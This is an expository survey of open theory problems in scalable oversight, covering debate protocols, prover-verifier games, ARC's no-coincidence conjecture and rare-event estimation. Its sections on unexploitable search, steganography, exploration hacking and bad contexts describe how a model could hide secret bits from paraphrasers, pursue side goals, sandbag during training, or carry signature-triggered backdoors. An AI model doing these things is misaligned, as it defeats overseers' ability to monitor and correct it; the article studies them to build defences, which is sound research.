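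Theorem 1.1 also assumes that an honest prover can query the oracle at every gate. If the oracle is a person, the prover will have to predict the answers instead, since asking a person millions of questions would defeat the purpose. A prover whose predictions are right 98% of the time would pass 80 checks only about 20% of the time, even if the computation is 30%-robust and the output is therefore correct. A verifier who tolerated a few mismatches could probably avoid this, because a 2% error rate is easy to distinguish from a 30% one. Someone would still have to prove a version of the theorem for such a verifier.

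The most serious limit is that the verifier needs a full description of the computation. For rewindable proofs, somebody has to specify in advance which questions to ask and how to combine the answers, whereas in a debate one of the debaters decides how to break its claim into parts. Chen and colleagues leave open the case where nobody knows how to do the task. Many of the tasks people want scalable oversight for are of this kind, so rewindable proofs do not yet replace debate.

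### Prover-verifier games

In UK AISI's four problems on prover-verifier games, the verifier learns from its exchanges with the prover. The verifiers described so far follow a fixed procedure and do not learn, but the results are still relevant to three of the four problems. The Alignment Project supported both Chen and colleagues and Guan and colleagues, so at least some of its money went to complexity theory.

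An earlier approach, introduced in 2024 by Noga Amit, Goldwasser and two colleagues, trains the prover. Their *self-proving models* give an answer and then prove it to a verifier in an interactive proof. For example, a model might say that two networks of points and lines are different, then play the coin-tossing game, in which it has to tell which network each shuffled copy came from. As Chen and colleagues describe the result, soundness holds on every input, as is standard, but completeness holds only on average over some distribution of inputs. If a model can prove 90% of its answers, users have to do without the other 10%, but the verifier will almost never accept a false answer, a protection that a 90% score on a test does not give. However, the approach covers only computations that already have interactive proofs, which excludes most tasks that depend on human judgement.

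1. **Are there good protocols for training a prover?** *Open.* UK AISI already listed self-proving models as previous research when it posed this problem. The newer protocols say what an honest prover should do, but not how to train a model to do it.

2. **What guarantees are possible, for which problems, and how well do those problems match real uses?** *Advanced.* Theorem 1.1 gives a guarantee for robust computations without any hardness assumption. Nobody has established which realistic oversight tasks are robust, and Chen and colleagues want experiments on this.

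3. **Are there tasks people want done for which a prover-verifier system provably cannot guarantee safety?** *Open.* The argument that checking is impossible uses a random oracle and an output that depends on every answer. A solution would have to show that some useful task has the same structure. A long argument in which a person has to judge every step is a natural candidate.

4. **Can anyone make the basic scheme more powerful or more practical?** *Advanced.* Rewinding makes checking cheaper for developers who control the prover's machine. Chen and colleagues suggest looking next at other classes of oracle, such as those that a simple machine learning model could learn, and at a formal account of redundancy. The example of the ten steps suggests that repeating each question will not be enough, and that a theorist would have to find a way to spread each step's influence across the whole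 computation, as an error-correcting code does with a message.

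## Oversight problems that still need a definition

Seven subjects on UK AISI's two theory pages include questions that nobody can yet settle with a proof, because their central terms have no exact definition. The table gives the kind of theorem each definition should make possible. All seven are open, although some have partial results under strong assumptions.

| Subject | What a good definition would let someone prove |
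|---|---|
| Independence of evidence | A limit on how often enough evidence fails together to reverse a conclusion |
| Systematic human error | An accepted answer would survive any small set of wrong judgements |
| Honesty | A debate returns the model's best guess, under weaker conditions than correctness needs |
| Unexploitable search | A model that does its task well cannot also pursue a side goal |
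| Hidden messages | A limit on how many bits a model can hide in a text |
| Exploration hacking | Training ends at an equilibrium, with no debater holding back |
| Small circuits and bad contexts | A method finds the inputs on which a partly understood model would misbehave |

### Evidence that fails together

Suppose five reports support a claim, and each is wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, all five are wrong in one case in 100,000. If they share a source that fails in 5% of cases, and its failure makes all five wrong, then all five are wrong in at least 5% of cases, which is at least 5,000 times as often.

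Checking the reports in pairs cannot rule this out. Suppose all five are wrong together in 1% of cases, and each is wrong alone in another 9%. Each report is then wrong 10% of the time, and any two are both wrong 1% of the time, as they would be if they were independent. But all five fail together 1,000 times as often as independence predicts. A trial on 300 questions with known answers would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one such failure, but debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows.

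The best formal attempt at a definition is *s-supportedness*, from the first version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025). It requires, roughly, that each question for the human judge have s independent pieces of supporting evidence. This made arguments stable, but s had to grow exponentially with the number of rounds. If each round multiplied s by four, a five-round debate would need about a thousand pieces of evidence per question. UK AISI has asked which topics satisfy s-supportedness, but the main text of the corrected version no longer mentions it, so it is unclear whether a theorem still relies on the condition.

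A replacement could limit joint failures directly, for example by requiring that the probability of most of the evidence failing together be at most δ. Somebody would still have to show that δ is small. With experimental evidence, people can trace reports back to their instruments and datasets, but conceptual arguments have no obvious equivalent. Developers also can't get independent opinions just by asking several AI systems. *TRACE* (2026) argues that language models from different vendors are strongly correlated because they learn from overlapping text, so their agreement means little without new evidence.

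UK AISI also asks whether a debate could settle questions about independence. Debate looks promising when one debater can name the shared source, but it doesn't help when neither knows about it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that debate and similar methods may fail because there is no good way to combine correlated evidence. Nobody appears to have published a new definition of independence since September 2025.

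### Judges who are wrong in unknown places

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving assumes that human judges are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions in some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. In a debate where Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it, he adds a rule that lets Bob choose questions that make up at most ε of μ and replace the judge's answer to any of them.

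If Alice's claim is false, Bob can correct exactly the answers that the judges get wrong. If it is true, she needs an argument that survives whichever answers he replaces. When both have unlimited computing power, she can win if and only if she has such an argument. This requirement resembles the robustness that rewindable proofs need, except that ε is a fraction of all the questions in μ, not just those the argument uses. If μ consists of 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, Bob can replace every answer in an argument that uses 100 questions or fewer.

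The main difficulty is choosing μ. If μ describes the questions people normally receive, trained debaters may ask strange questions that rarely come up elsewhere. Judges could be wrong about all of these and still be right about 99% of questions drawn from μ. If μ describes the questions that trained debaters actually ask, developers can determine it from the debates, but they have less reason to believe that judges are right about 99% of those questions.

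One commenter pointed out another problem by replacing the judge with an oracle that decides whether a computer program halts. The answers relevant to any one program are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob can replace them all. The same could happen with specialised human knowledge. For example, if questions about a rare disease make up 0.5% of μ, Bob can replace every answer about that disease, so Alice can't establish anything about it. A better definition would probably have to limit the pattern of the errors as well as their number.

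Experiments on judges could help identify such patterns. *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, studies one way evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors. If developers know where a bias occurs, they may be able to handle it separately and reserve ε for errors they cannot locate.

The value of ε is also hard to determine, because judges are most needed where no known correct answers are available to check theirs against. A reply to the post suggested having larger teams of experts recheck some answers, or raising ε until the debates stop being useful and then lowering it a little. The second method would find the largest ε at which debates are still useful, which may be smaller than the judges' real error rate.

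The rule is also impractical because Bob's set of questions may be too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start and restoring it to ask about each question separately. This uses the same ability as rewindable proofs, but the saved copy would have to anticipate the whole debate. If the debaters have limited computing power, Bob can choose only sets he can describe efficiently, and Irving was not confident about what guarantee would remain. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still listed systematic human error as something a better protocol should address.

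### Honest guesses

UK AISI wants a definition of honesty for questions on which nobody can guarantee a correct answer. Under its candidate definition, a model is honest if no small circuit with access to the model's own strategies can tell its correct runs from its incorrect ones more than O(ε) better than chance. The idea is that if such a circuit can pick out the model's wrong answers, the model could have recognized them as wrong.

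The definition depends on what "chance" means. Suppose a model answers 100 easy yes-or-no questions and 100 hard ones, and gets all of the easy ones and 60 of the hard ones right. A test that labels every easy answer right and every hard answer wrong catches all 40 mistakes. Flagging half of the answers at random would catch about 20. If "chance" means random flagging, the model counts as dishonest even though it always gave its best guess.

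"Chance" could also mean the score from marking every answer as correct. The table compares the honest model with one that gives the opposite of its best guess on every hard question.

| | Calling every answer right | Test that calls hard answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model that gives its best guesses | 160 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
| Model that reverses them on hard questions | 140 of 200 | 160 of 200 |

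The test beats the baseline only for the lying model, so this reading separates the two. It also fits UK AISI's view that honesty is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. If a model is wrong on only a fraction ε of questions, no test can beat the baseline by more than ε, so it automatically counts as honest. But this leaves a gap, because the model could lie on those questions and still pass.

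A definition of honesty would be most useful if it also reduced the computation debaters need. UK AISI hopes that aiming for honesty would do this and also allow arguments that are less stable.

### Choices that the task leaves open

A model that answers correctly and honestly can still have choices to exploit. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* makes this point about debates, where a correct verdict leaves open which true claims the debaters present and in what order. In *Unexploitable search* (2025), Pfau and Irving ask how to make a model choose at random among equally good solutions.

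A model whose average visible reward is within ε of a near-optimal model's could still optimise a secret reward or encode secret bits in its choices. One version of the problem is to prevent the secret optimisation, and the other is to limit the number of secret bits. If every request has 1,024 equally good solutions, the model can encode ten bits in each answer, or 10,000 bits in a thousand answers. A limit on the bits would roughly imply a limit on secret goals, which matter more for safety.

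Their proposed game has three steps:

1. Bob secretly chooses a rule that flags some outputs as "evil".
2. Alice produces an output, and she wins if the rule does not flag it.
3. If the rule flags it, Bob wins only if he can produce an unflagged output with a similar score.

Suppose there are four equally good programs, one with a hidden weakness. If Alice always chooses the weak one, Bob can flag it and win every time. If Bob has unlimited computing power, his best strategy is to flag three of the four programs at random. Alice's best strategy is to choose each program with probability 1/4.

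Pfau and Irving apply this more widely by assuming that near every bad output there is a good one with a similar score, such as the same program without the weakness. Alice's outputs are then good at least half the time. An attack that needs weaknesses planted in many separate answers is therefore very unlikely to succeed, provided the weaknesses appear independently. But half is far too low when a single bad answer could be disastrous. A theorist would also have to define "near".

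With unlimited computing power, existing methods that reward randomness reach the same equilibrium. In practice, they can add randomness in harmless ways, such as by varying variable names. Pfau and Irving suggest restricting Bob to rules that a short prompt can describe, so that the game ignores such details. One commenter objected that if a prompt can describe code with a security flaw, another can describe code without one. Bob could then flag safe code, which would push even a well-behaved Alice to write flawed code about half the time. The person who replied conceded that the game probably can't keep the total rate of hidden flaws low, but defended the weaker aim of making it hard for Alice to serve the same side goal across many answers.

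Longer hash values would not solve the problem either. Removing all the freedom in a long program might take thousands of bits, and there is no efficient way to find a good program that matches such a hash. UK AISI also warns that a model could underperform on purpose. If developers tighten a restriction until the model's score drops, the model could lower its score early so that they stop tightening it too soon.

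### Messages hidden in text

UK AISI's problems on steganography are also about limiting the secret bits in a model's choices. Paraphrasing a text with another model may remove bits hidden in the wording. But if the paraphrase keeps six recommendations in their original order, the order alone can carry more than nine bits, because there are 720 ways to arrange them. A useful bound on how many hidden bits survive paraphrasing needs a definition of which differences in meaning the model was free to choose.

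UK AISI points to theoretical work by Christian Cachin, who measures how much the distribution of messages with hidden content differs from that of ordinary messages. Applying this measure to a language model requires knowing how the model would write without hidden content, and there may be no reliable example of that. The question is also practical, because two studies from 2025 show, according to UK AISI, that models can develop ciphers spontaneously.

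UK AISI also asks how to turn a weak sign of steganography into strong evidence. Suppose 100 of 100,000 texts contain hidden messages, and a test catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the innocent texts. It flags about 5,100 texts, and fewer than 2% of them contain hidden messages. If three such tests make independent errors and all three flag the same text, the chance that it contains a hidden message rises to about 85%. But if the same odd phrasing triggers all three, the second and third flags add almost no evidence. A good definition of independence would help here as well.

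### Behaviour that training does not bring out

The theorems about debate describe equilibria, but exploration hacking can stop training from reaching one. If a debater gives its best answer only once in a million attempts, 100,000 training debates have about a 10% chance of including that answer. A definition of exploration hacking has to compare what the model does with what it could do, and people can observe only what it does.

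Ordinary learning theory's guarantee of near-optimal results for convex problems doesn't cover neural network training, which isn't convex. UK AISI hopes that *singular learning theory*, which applies more closely to neural networks, will do better. UK AISI also suggests freezing one debater and training the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is evidence that the debaters had not been holding back, but the evidence is weak if the debater being trained is still holding back. Another idea is to let debaters extend a correct answer that could be better. This would give each debater a reason to reveal what its opponent leaves out, unless the two are colluding.

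A method for eliciting bad contexts could reveal the arguments that debaters avoid. *Eliciting bad contexts* (2025), by Irving and colleagues, describes a model that behaves well in one context but "knows" of a related context in which it would misbehave. The task is to find that related context. Anyone who finds it can confirm it by running the model, if they can recognise the bad behaviour.

It is hard to specify which contexts should count. With enough searching, an attacker can find a *jailbreak*, an input that gets around a model's safety training, so a definition that allows no bad output on any input may be impossible to meet. One commenter proposed counting only long chains of bad outputs. Someone replied that a strong jailbreak could start such a chain too, and suggested also requiring that the inputs be non-adversarial. That requirement is hard to define because neither a news headline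 from 2032 nor a string tuned by an attacker has ever appeared in ordinary use, yet only the headline should count.

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) tests methods that modify a text to bring out a chosen behaviour while keeping the text fluent. Requiring fluency rules out gibberish, but not a well-written jailbreak. There may also be bad contexts that the model could not construct. For example, a model could misbehave only when it receives a message with a certain digital signature, which it can check but not forge.

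UK AISI's small-circuits model might make the search easier. Suppose researchers know that an AI system helps with harmful requests only when it classifies the user as an administrator and the situation as not a test. They don't know how it classifies the request, the user or the situation. These three yes-or-no classifications have only eight combinations, so researchers can identify the dangerous one by hand, but they still have to find an input that produces it.

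UK AISI asks whether eliciting bad contexts is possible in any nontrivial setting of this kind, and whether backdoors would still be hard to detect, given that most encryption needs large circuits. The answer depends on what the heuristic functions can compute. If they can compute anything, somebody could hide the encryption inside one of them, and the small circuit on top would not reveal it. If they are simple enough that anyone can work out which inputs produce which judgements, the problem becomes trivial. A theorist has to find a class of functions between these extremes that also resembles the parts of a real network.

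## The computational no-coincidence conjecture

Many of the oversight problems still lack definitions, but ARC's no-coincidence conjecture has an exact statement. The conjecture is roughly that if a computation has a property it would almost never have by chance, there is a short explanation for it that a machine can check.

### Where the conjecture came from

Timothy Gowers asked why mathematicians believe some statements that nobody has proved. They expect, for instance, that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π. If the digit 3 made up 11% instead, that would be an outrageous coincidence, and Gowers's principle is that such coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. The reason need not be a proof. For example, primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave remainder 1. Mathematicians have a good heuristic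 explanation for this, but can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) came to the same idea through its 2022 work on heuristic arguments, which assumes that whenever an estimate is badly wrong, there is a reason that can be pointed out. ARC turned this assumption into a conjecture in 2023, and Eric Neyman published it in February 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

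ARC first tried simpler settings, according to its researchers' comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*. One was counting triangles in a random network. Suppose a network has three groups of 10,000 points, and any two points from different groups are linked with probability 1/100. It will have about a million triangles, so ten million would be an outrageous coincidence. ARC proved that a fast verifier can confirm such an excess given a short hint. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to other polygons and to the permanent of a matrix. ARC concluded that these settings were too simple to test the principle.

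It then considered circuits that output a single bit, where the coincidence is that the bit is always 1. This version failed for two reasons. A verifier could try a few random inputs, without needing any explanation. Many natural kinds of deep random circuit also give the same output on every input, so there would be nothing surprising to explain.

### The exact statement

The published version uses *reversible* circuits, in which no gate ever maps two different inputs to the same output. Let C be a reversible circuit that takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which reads C and an advice string π, such that:

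- **Every circuit with P has a certificate:** If C has property P, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C for which V accepts.
- **Most random circuits have none:** For 99% of random reversible circuits, there is no π for which V accepts.

Neyman suggests building a random circuit from n² layers of n gates. Each gate is drawn uniformly from the 40,320 reversible three-bit gates and acts on randomly assigned wires.

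In one of the simplest certificates, the advice identifies a wire among the last n whose value is only ever kept or flipped as it passes through the circuit, with an odd number of flips. If the wire starts at 0, it ends at 1, so the output cannot end in n zeros. V checks each gate along the wire's path.

V can also accept circuits that lack property P, provided it doesn't accept too many random ones. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n. The end of the output then depends on only n free bits, which gives 2^n cases, each with a 1 in 2^n chance of violating P. About 37% of such circuits have no violation. If the circuits have no other structure, V can't distinguish that 37% from the rest, so to accept them it has to accept every circuit of this kind, including the 63% that lack P.

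Whether the conjecture is trivial depends on the choice of gates. Theorists often build reversible circuits from Toffoli gates, which flip one bit when two others are both 1. As one commenter pointed out, a circuit made only of these gates always maps the all-zeros input to itself. No such circuit has property P, so V can reject everything and the conjecture is trivially true. Aaronson mentions Toffoli gates when he describes the conjecture, but a theorist working on it should use Neyman's gates instead.

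### Certificates of the opposite kind

A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" has one. Property P is in coNP because a single bad input proves that a circuit lacks it, and anyone can run the circuit on that input and see the n zeros. The conjecture is about certificates that a circuit has P, meaning that none of the 2^(2n) candidate inputs is bad.

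In general, theorists do not expect such certificates to exist, because deciding whether a circuit has property P is coNP-hard. Take any ordinary circuit D with n input bits and one output bit. Build a reversible circuit that runs D on its own first n bits and flips its last n bits whenever D outputs 0. An input that ends in n zeros then gives an output that ends in n zeros only if D outputs 1. The new circuit therefore has property P exactly when D never outputs 1, which is a standard coNP-complete question. (ARC has this the wrong way round in a footnote, where "satisfiable" should be "unsatisfiable".)

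If V had to reject every circuit without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC's researchers, like most theorists, think is false. The conjecture's plausibility therefore depends on allowing V to be wrong about 1% of random circuits, which is a much easier requirement to meet. For example, V could accept any circuit with an unusual mix of gate types without checking for P, because very few random circuits have one.

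### The version for neural networks

Aaronson describes a version in which C is a neural network that takes 2n bits and returns n real numbers. The problem is to distinguish two cases:

- **NO:** The weights are independent draws from a standard normal distribution.
- **YES:** On every input, at least one of the n outputs is positive.

An all-negative output stands for a catastrophe, such as the model deciding to kill everyone. An input that produces such an output is a short certificate for the NO case, so this problem is also in coNP. Aaronson credits Paul Christiano with the conjecture that it is in NP as well. This would mean that every YES case has a short certificate showing, with perhaps 99% confidence, that the network is not just random.

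If n is 10, there are 2^20 inputs, or about a million. If each of the ten outputs is equally likely to be positive or negative, a given input makes all of them negative with probability 1/1,024, so a random network should have about 1,024 such inputs. If the outputs on different inputs are also independent, the chance that the network has none is about e^-1024, or 1 in 10^445.

At this size, a few thousand random tries can find a bad input. At n = 100, a random network should have about 10^30 bad inputs, but each random try has only a 1 in 10^30 chance of hitting one. A tester who finds none has learned almost nothing, so a verifier cannot replace the certificate with random tests.

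### When random networks behave randomly

These odds assume that a random network's outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) showed in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that this depends on the *activation function*, the function each neuron applies to its input. In very wide networks, with the weights scaled to keep signals from growing or shrinking, the outputs become nearly independent as depth increases if and only if the activation function is nonlinear and its average output is zero when its input follows a standard normal distribution.

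The proof follows the correlation between two inputs from layer to layer. Each layer turns a correlation k into a weighted average of 1, k, k², k³ and so on, with weights that depend on the activation function. The weight on the constant 1 is zero exactly when the activation function has an average of zero. If this weight is positive, even uncorrelated inputs become correlated after one layer.

ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero, so its average is positive. If two inputs start with a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.90 after ten ReLU layers. Subtracting 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, from ReLU makes its average zero, and the correlation after ten layers is then about 0.05. Tanh needs no shift because it is symmetric around zero, so its average is already zero.

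In a random deep ReLU network, almost every input gives nearly the same output. That output is all negative with probability about 1 in 2^n, so nearly every random network would be a YES case. There would be no coincidence to explain, and the two cases would usually be impossible to tell apart. With a zero-average function, a YES case should be very rare, so it makes sense to ask why it occurs. But the theorem is about typical random networks and doesn't establish whether the rare exceptions have short certificates.

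The theorem also does not by itself prove that YES cases are rare. At polynomial width, Dunbar and Aaronson establish only that the dependence between outputs is polynomially small, which is far larger than the 1 in 2^n chance of an all-negative output. For reversible circuits, they cite a result by Gay and colleagues that the dependence is exponentially small.

Both published statements of the network version need a small correction. In Dunbar and Aaronson's preprint, the network has n input bits instead of 2n. A random network would then have one bad input on average, and about 37% of networks would have none. V has to accept all of those, so it cannot reject 99% of random networks. Aaronson's version has 2n input bits, but they are 0s and 1s. In a tanh network without bias terms, an input of all zeros gives an output of all zeros. That output has no positive entry, so there would be no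 YES cases. Using 2n inputs that are each −1 or 1, with tanh as the activation function, avoids both problems.

### Reasons for belief and for doubt

ARC's main argument is that property P is too unlikely for any circuit to have it by chance. At n = 20, there are fewer than 10^70,000 circuits of the kind Neyman describes. If each behaved like a random permutation, it would have property P with a probability of about 1 in 10^455,000. One would then expect no circuit to have the property, but some do, such as the one that flips every bit. ARC infers that any circuit with property P must have some special structure.

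A commenter argued that many mathematical facts are true for no particular reason. Hilton, who works on the same programme, replied that if ten bits are enough to specify a statement, there are 1,024 such statements, and if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck. ARC does not claim that those ten are true for a reason. It claims this only for coincidences too unlikely to be explained by the number of statements somebody could have picked.

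Aaronson is sceptical. He thinks that when a network meets the YES condition, the default may be that it does so "for some totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". The counting argument leaves this possibility open. It shows only that a circuit with property P cannot behave like a random permutation, and a circuit can depart from random behaviour in a way that takes exponentially many bits to explain.

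ARC also has some experimental evidence. According to Neyman, when ARC sampled small reversible circuits with property P, the reason each had the property was obvious from looking at the circuit. This evidence is limited because random sampling mostly finds the most common reasons, while the conjecture covers every circuit with property P. At n = 10, the single-wire structure described earlier occurs in at least 1 in 10^155 random circuits, far more than the 1 in 10^445 expected from chance. Nearly every sampled circuit could therefore have a simple reason even if a few had inscrutable ones.

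Cryptography gives a reason to doubt that V could work without advice. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues base a method of obfuscating programs on the assumption that long random reversible circuits look random even when their function is known. If this holds for functions with property P, no efficient test could recognise those circuits without advice. The conjecture could still be true, because suitable advice might exist. For example, the advice for an obfuscated simple circuit could be the original circuit and the random choices made while obfuscating it.

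One of the conjecture's proposers said that many theoretical computer scientists think it is false. ARC has nevertheless become more ambitious. In 2025, its researchers were willing to accept that some facts about a computation, such as a queen being worth nine pawns in chess, have no explanation. A current ARC researcher wrote in a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a former ARC researcher's critique, that ARC now expects to explain everything in a purely computational system. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes to find a single explanation of roughly the same size.

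### Attempts to refute or strengthen it

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a proof, refutation or counterexample. The known attempts are informal, and most date from around the time of Neyman's post.

One possible line of attack starts from random logical formulas with so many conditions that almost none of the formulas can be satisfied. Proving that such a formula is unsatisfiable usually takes exponentially many steps in standard proof systems. But awestover came to accept in *refuting NCP* that such examples do not count. These formulas are normally unsatisfiable, and the principle requires a reason only for exceptions.

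A commenter on Neyman's post argued the opposite, that nobody could prove a counterexample. A counterexample would have to be an infinite family of circuits with property P. Any proof that they all have it would be a finite text, so it could serve as the advice for every circuit in the family. Neyman replied that this excludes only explicit counterexamples. Somebody might still prove that every possible V misses some circuit, without identifying it.

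*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a 2025 post, tries to raise the 99% arbitrarily close to 100%. It assumes a slightly weaker conjecture, in which the 99% applies only to random circuits without property P. Some of these circuits still wrongly pass V's test. The post proposes translating every circuit that passes into a new circuit and testing that too. If each round removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining errors, enough rounds reduce the error below any target.

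However, V's running time may grow exponentially as the allowed error shrinks. The argument also depends on an unproved assumption about the translation, called Reduction-Regularity. In one reply, supporters of the conjecture said they saw no clear reason to believe this assumption. The post's author leans towards thinking the conjecture is false, but the supporters' reply also called the amplified version plausible, so the result has not settled the disagreement.

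### What an answer would change

The two versions have different statuses:

- **Random reversible circuits:** *Open.* The amplification result depends on an assumption that nobody has justified.
- **Random neural networks:** *Advanced.* Dunbar and Aaronson identified the activation functions for which the question makes sense, but they take no position on the answer.

The conjecture seems unlikely to be proved or refuted outright. If NP = coNP, there is a V that makes no mistakes, so refuting the conjecture would prove that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP. Theorists have failed to prove either for decades. ARC thinks that if the conjecture is true, it is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by chance. UK AISI's request for a proof may therefore be impossible to meet.

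A theorist is more likely to succeed with a conditional result or a candidate verifier. A refutation that assumed only that standard cryptography is secure would leave the problem formally unsolved, but it would persuade most theorists. ARC thinks it is realistic to find a specific V that probably works, even if nobody can prove that it does. Other researchers could then test V by looking for circuits that have property P but for which V accepts no certificate.

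A working V would be a formal checker for heuristic arguments, but it might not meet all of ARC's needs. The conjecture does not require the advice to describe the circuit's structure in any natural way, or guarantee that anyone could find the advice efficiently. ARC hopes to get around the second problem by recording a network's structure as it forms during training.

ARC says that if the conjecture were false, it might stop believing that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change direction. Dunbar and Aaronson say a refutation would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, and that people should expect to find them inside AI models. The conjecture's wording doesn't support a claim that strong, because a refutation would show only that every verifier either fails on some circuits with property P or accepts too many random ones. The circuits a verifier misses could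 be extremely rare, and training might never produce anything like them.

ARC's own progress may be a better guide than either outcome. In its mid-2026 account of its research, ARC still relies on the informal principle but does not fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure and using it in an estimate. An ARC researcher wrote there that good toy examples would be a big win and continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

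## Estimating a network's behaviour without sampling

The no-coincidence conjecture is about whether explanations exist, and ARC wants to use those explanations in calculations. Given a network's weights and a distribution of inputs, the task is to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling would with the same amount of computation. This includes estimating the probability of a rare event, which is the average of an output that is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't.

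### Why sampling fails on rare events

If a model misbehaves on one input in a million, a tester who tries 100 million random inputs should see 100 failures, give or take about 10, so the estimate has a relative error of about 10%. In general, estimating a small probability p with a relative error of r takes about 1/(r²p) samples.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that if the probability of failure is below 1/N, estimating it from N samples gives a larger error than always guessing zero. The tester usually sees no failures, and a single failure in the sample makes the estimate far too high.

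Relying on samples also limits training. ARC describes a simple scheme in which one system judges whether a model's outputs are catastrophic, a search looks for the inputs that make catastrophes most likely, and training then makes them less likely. The scheme has two weaknesses: a clever model might fool the judge, and training cannot reduce a failure that never appears in the samples. ARC's estimation problems address the second.

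Knowing the network's structure can greatly reduce the number of inputs needed to estimate a rare event's probability. In ARC's example, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions that each hold for one input in a million, so its probability is 10^-18. Estimating that directly by sampling would take about 10^18 inputs, but a few million are enough to estimate the probability of each condition separately.

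### 2022: a general estimator

In 2022, Christiano and colleagues looked for a general procedure for turning heuristic arguments into estimates of mathematical quantities. One method they introduced, *cumulant propagation*, is still central to ARC's work. It carries a rough description of the network's activity forward, one layer at a time, without running the network on any input.

Suppose a tiny network's input X follows a standard normal distribution. The first layer computes ReLU(X) and ReLU(−X), and the second subtracts one from the other and applies ReLU again. The true average output is 0.399, but the estimate depends on how much the estimator tracks about the first layer's outputs.

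| What the estimator tracks | Its description of the difference | Estimated output |
|---|---|---|
| Averages | Always 0 | 0 |
| Averages and variances | Average 0, variance 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Averages, variances and the covariance | Average 0, variance 1 | 0.399 |

Averages are first-order *cumulants*, and variances and covariances are second-order cumulants. Higher-order cumulants measure how far the activity departs from a normal distribution. The second order is enough here because the difference is exactly X, but larger networks often need higher orders.

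ARC had no standard for deciding when such an estimate was good enough, so nobody could say whether a proposed estimator solved the problem.

### 2023: the matrix completion bounty

A layer with n neurons has about n²/2 covariances, so it is tempting to track only some of them. An incomplete list can be impossible, however. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.62. A symmetric table of numbers is a possible table of covariances exactly when it is *positive semidefinite*. In 2023, ARC offered $5,000 for an answer to either of two questions:

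1. Given m entries of an n×n matrix, including the diagonal, can an algorithm decide in roughly nm steps whether some positive semidefinite matrix contains them all?
2. Given a matrix A and m positions, can an algorithm find, in roughly nm steps, a positive semidefinite matrix that agrees with AAᵀ at those positions?

If n is 10,000 and m is 100,000, the algorithm can use about a billion steps, while ordinary multiplication of the full matrices takes about a trillion. A proof, under a known hardness assumption, that no such algorithm exists would also have won the contest. ARC closed the contest without a complete solution to either question. In 2026, ARC described its earlier prizes as either more pedagogical or less central to its agenda.

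These questions were much more precise than the search for a general estimator, but ARC's later goal made them less pressing. Under that goal, an estimator that competes with n random samples can take about n³ steps, enough to calculate every covariance.

### 2024: rare outputs of small language models

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) next tested estimators on small trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*. Each model always output the token (a word or part of a word) to which it assigned the highest probability, and the task was to estimate how often the model would output a particular token.

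The models had one to four layers. Running them on 2^32 inputs, or about 4.3 billion, established the true answers, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each method could use only about as much computation as 2^16 (65,536) runs, too few to expect even one sighting of the token. ARC compared two approaches:

- **Importance sampling** favours inputs that make the token more likely, then corrects for the bias. If it draws some input a thousand times too often, each occurrence counts for a thousandth.
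- **Activation extrapolation** runs ordinary inputs, fits a simple distribution to the activity inside the network, and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the token.

Both methods beat naive sampling, but importance sampling did better, as Hilton later reported. This was awkward for ARC, because importance sampling works only if somebody can find inputs that cause the behaviour. It would fail on a model that shows the behaviour only when its input contains a digital signature that testers can't forge. When UK AISI added estimating rare probabilities to its problem list, it accepted methods of either kind but relayed ARC's intuition that those without sampling may scale further. It would welcome even an algorithm far too slow to run.

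ARC still aims to estimate the probability of rare events, but it no longer uses trained transformers as its main test, because it finds good estimators for trained networks hard to design even when the networks are tiny. It now hopes to start with random networks, which are less realistic, and then work out how to update the estimator at each step of training.

### 2025: competing with sampling

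ARC's new standard was the *matching sampling principle*. For every network architecture M, it says, there is an estimator G such that every setting θ of the weights has an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, for which G meets three conditions at any tolerance ε:

1. G takes at most about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output, which is what 1/ε² random samples would achieve.
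3. G is mechanistic.

This has a loophole, because π could simply contain the answer. ARC therefore gives the network a second input, the context c, and requires G to be accurate on average over random contexts. If c has 100 bits, there are 2^100 answers, far too many for π to contain.

The third condition has no formal definition. ARC's working rule is that G must never extrapolate from the inputs it has tried to those it hasn't. Suppose an explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, and G gets a 1 on each of the hundred inputs it tries. A sampler would estimate an average of 1, but a mechanistic estimator would return 100/2^n, where 2^n is the number of possible inputs, because it would still use 0 as its estimate for the untried inputs.

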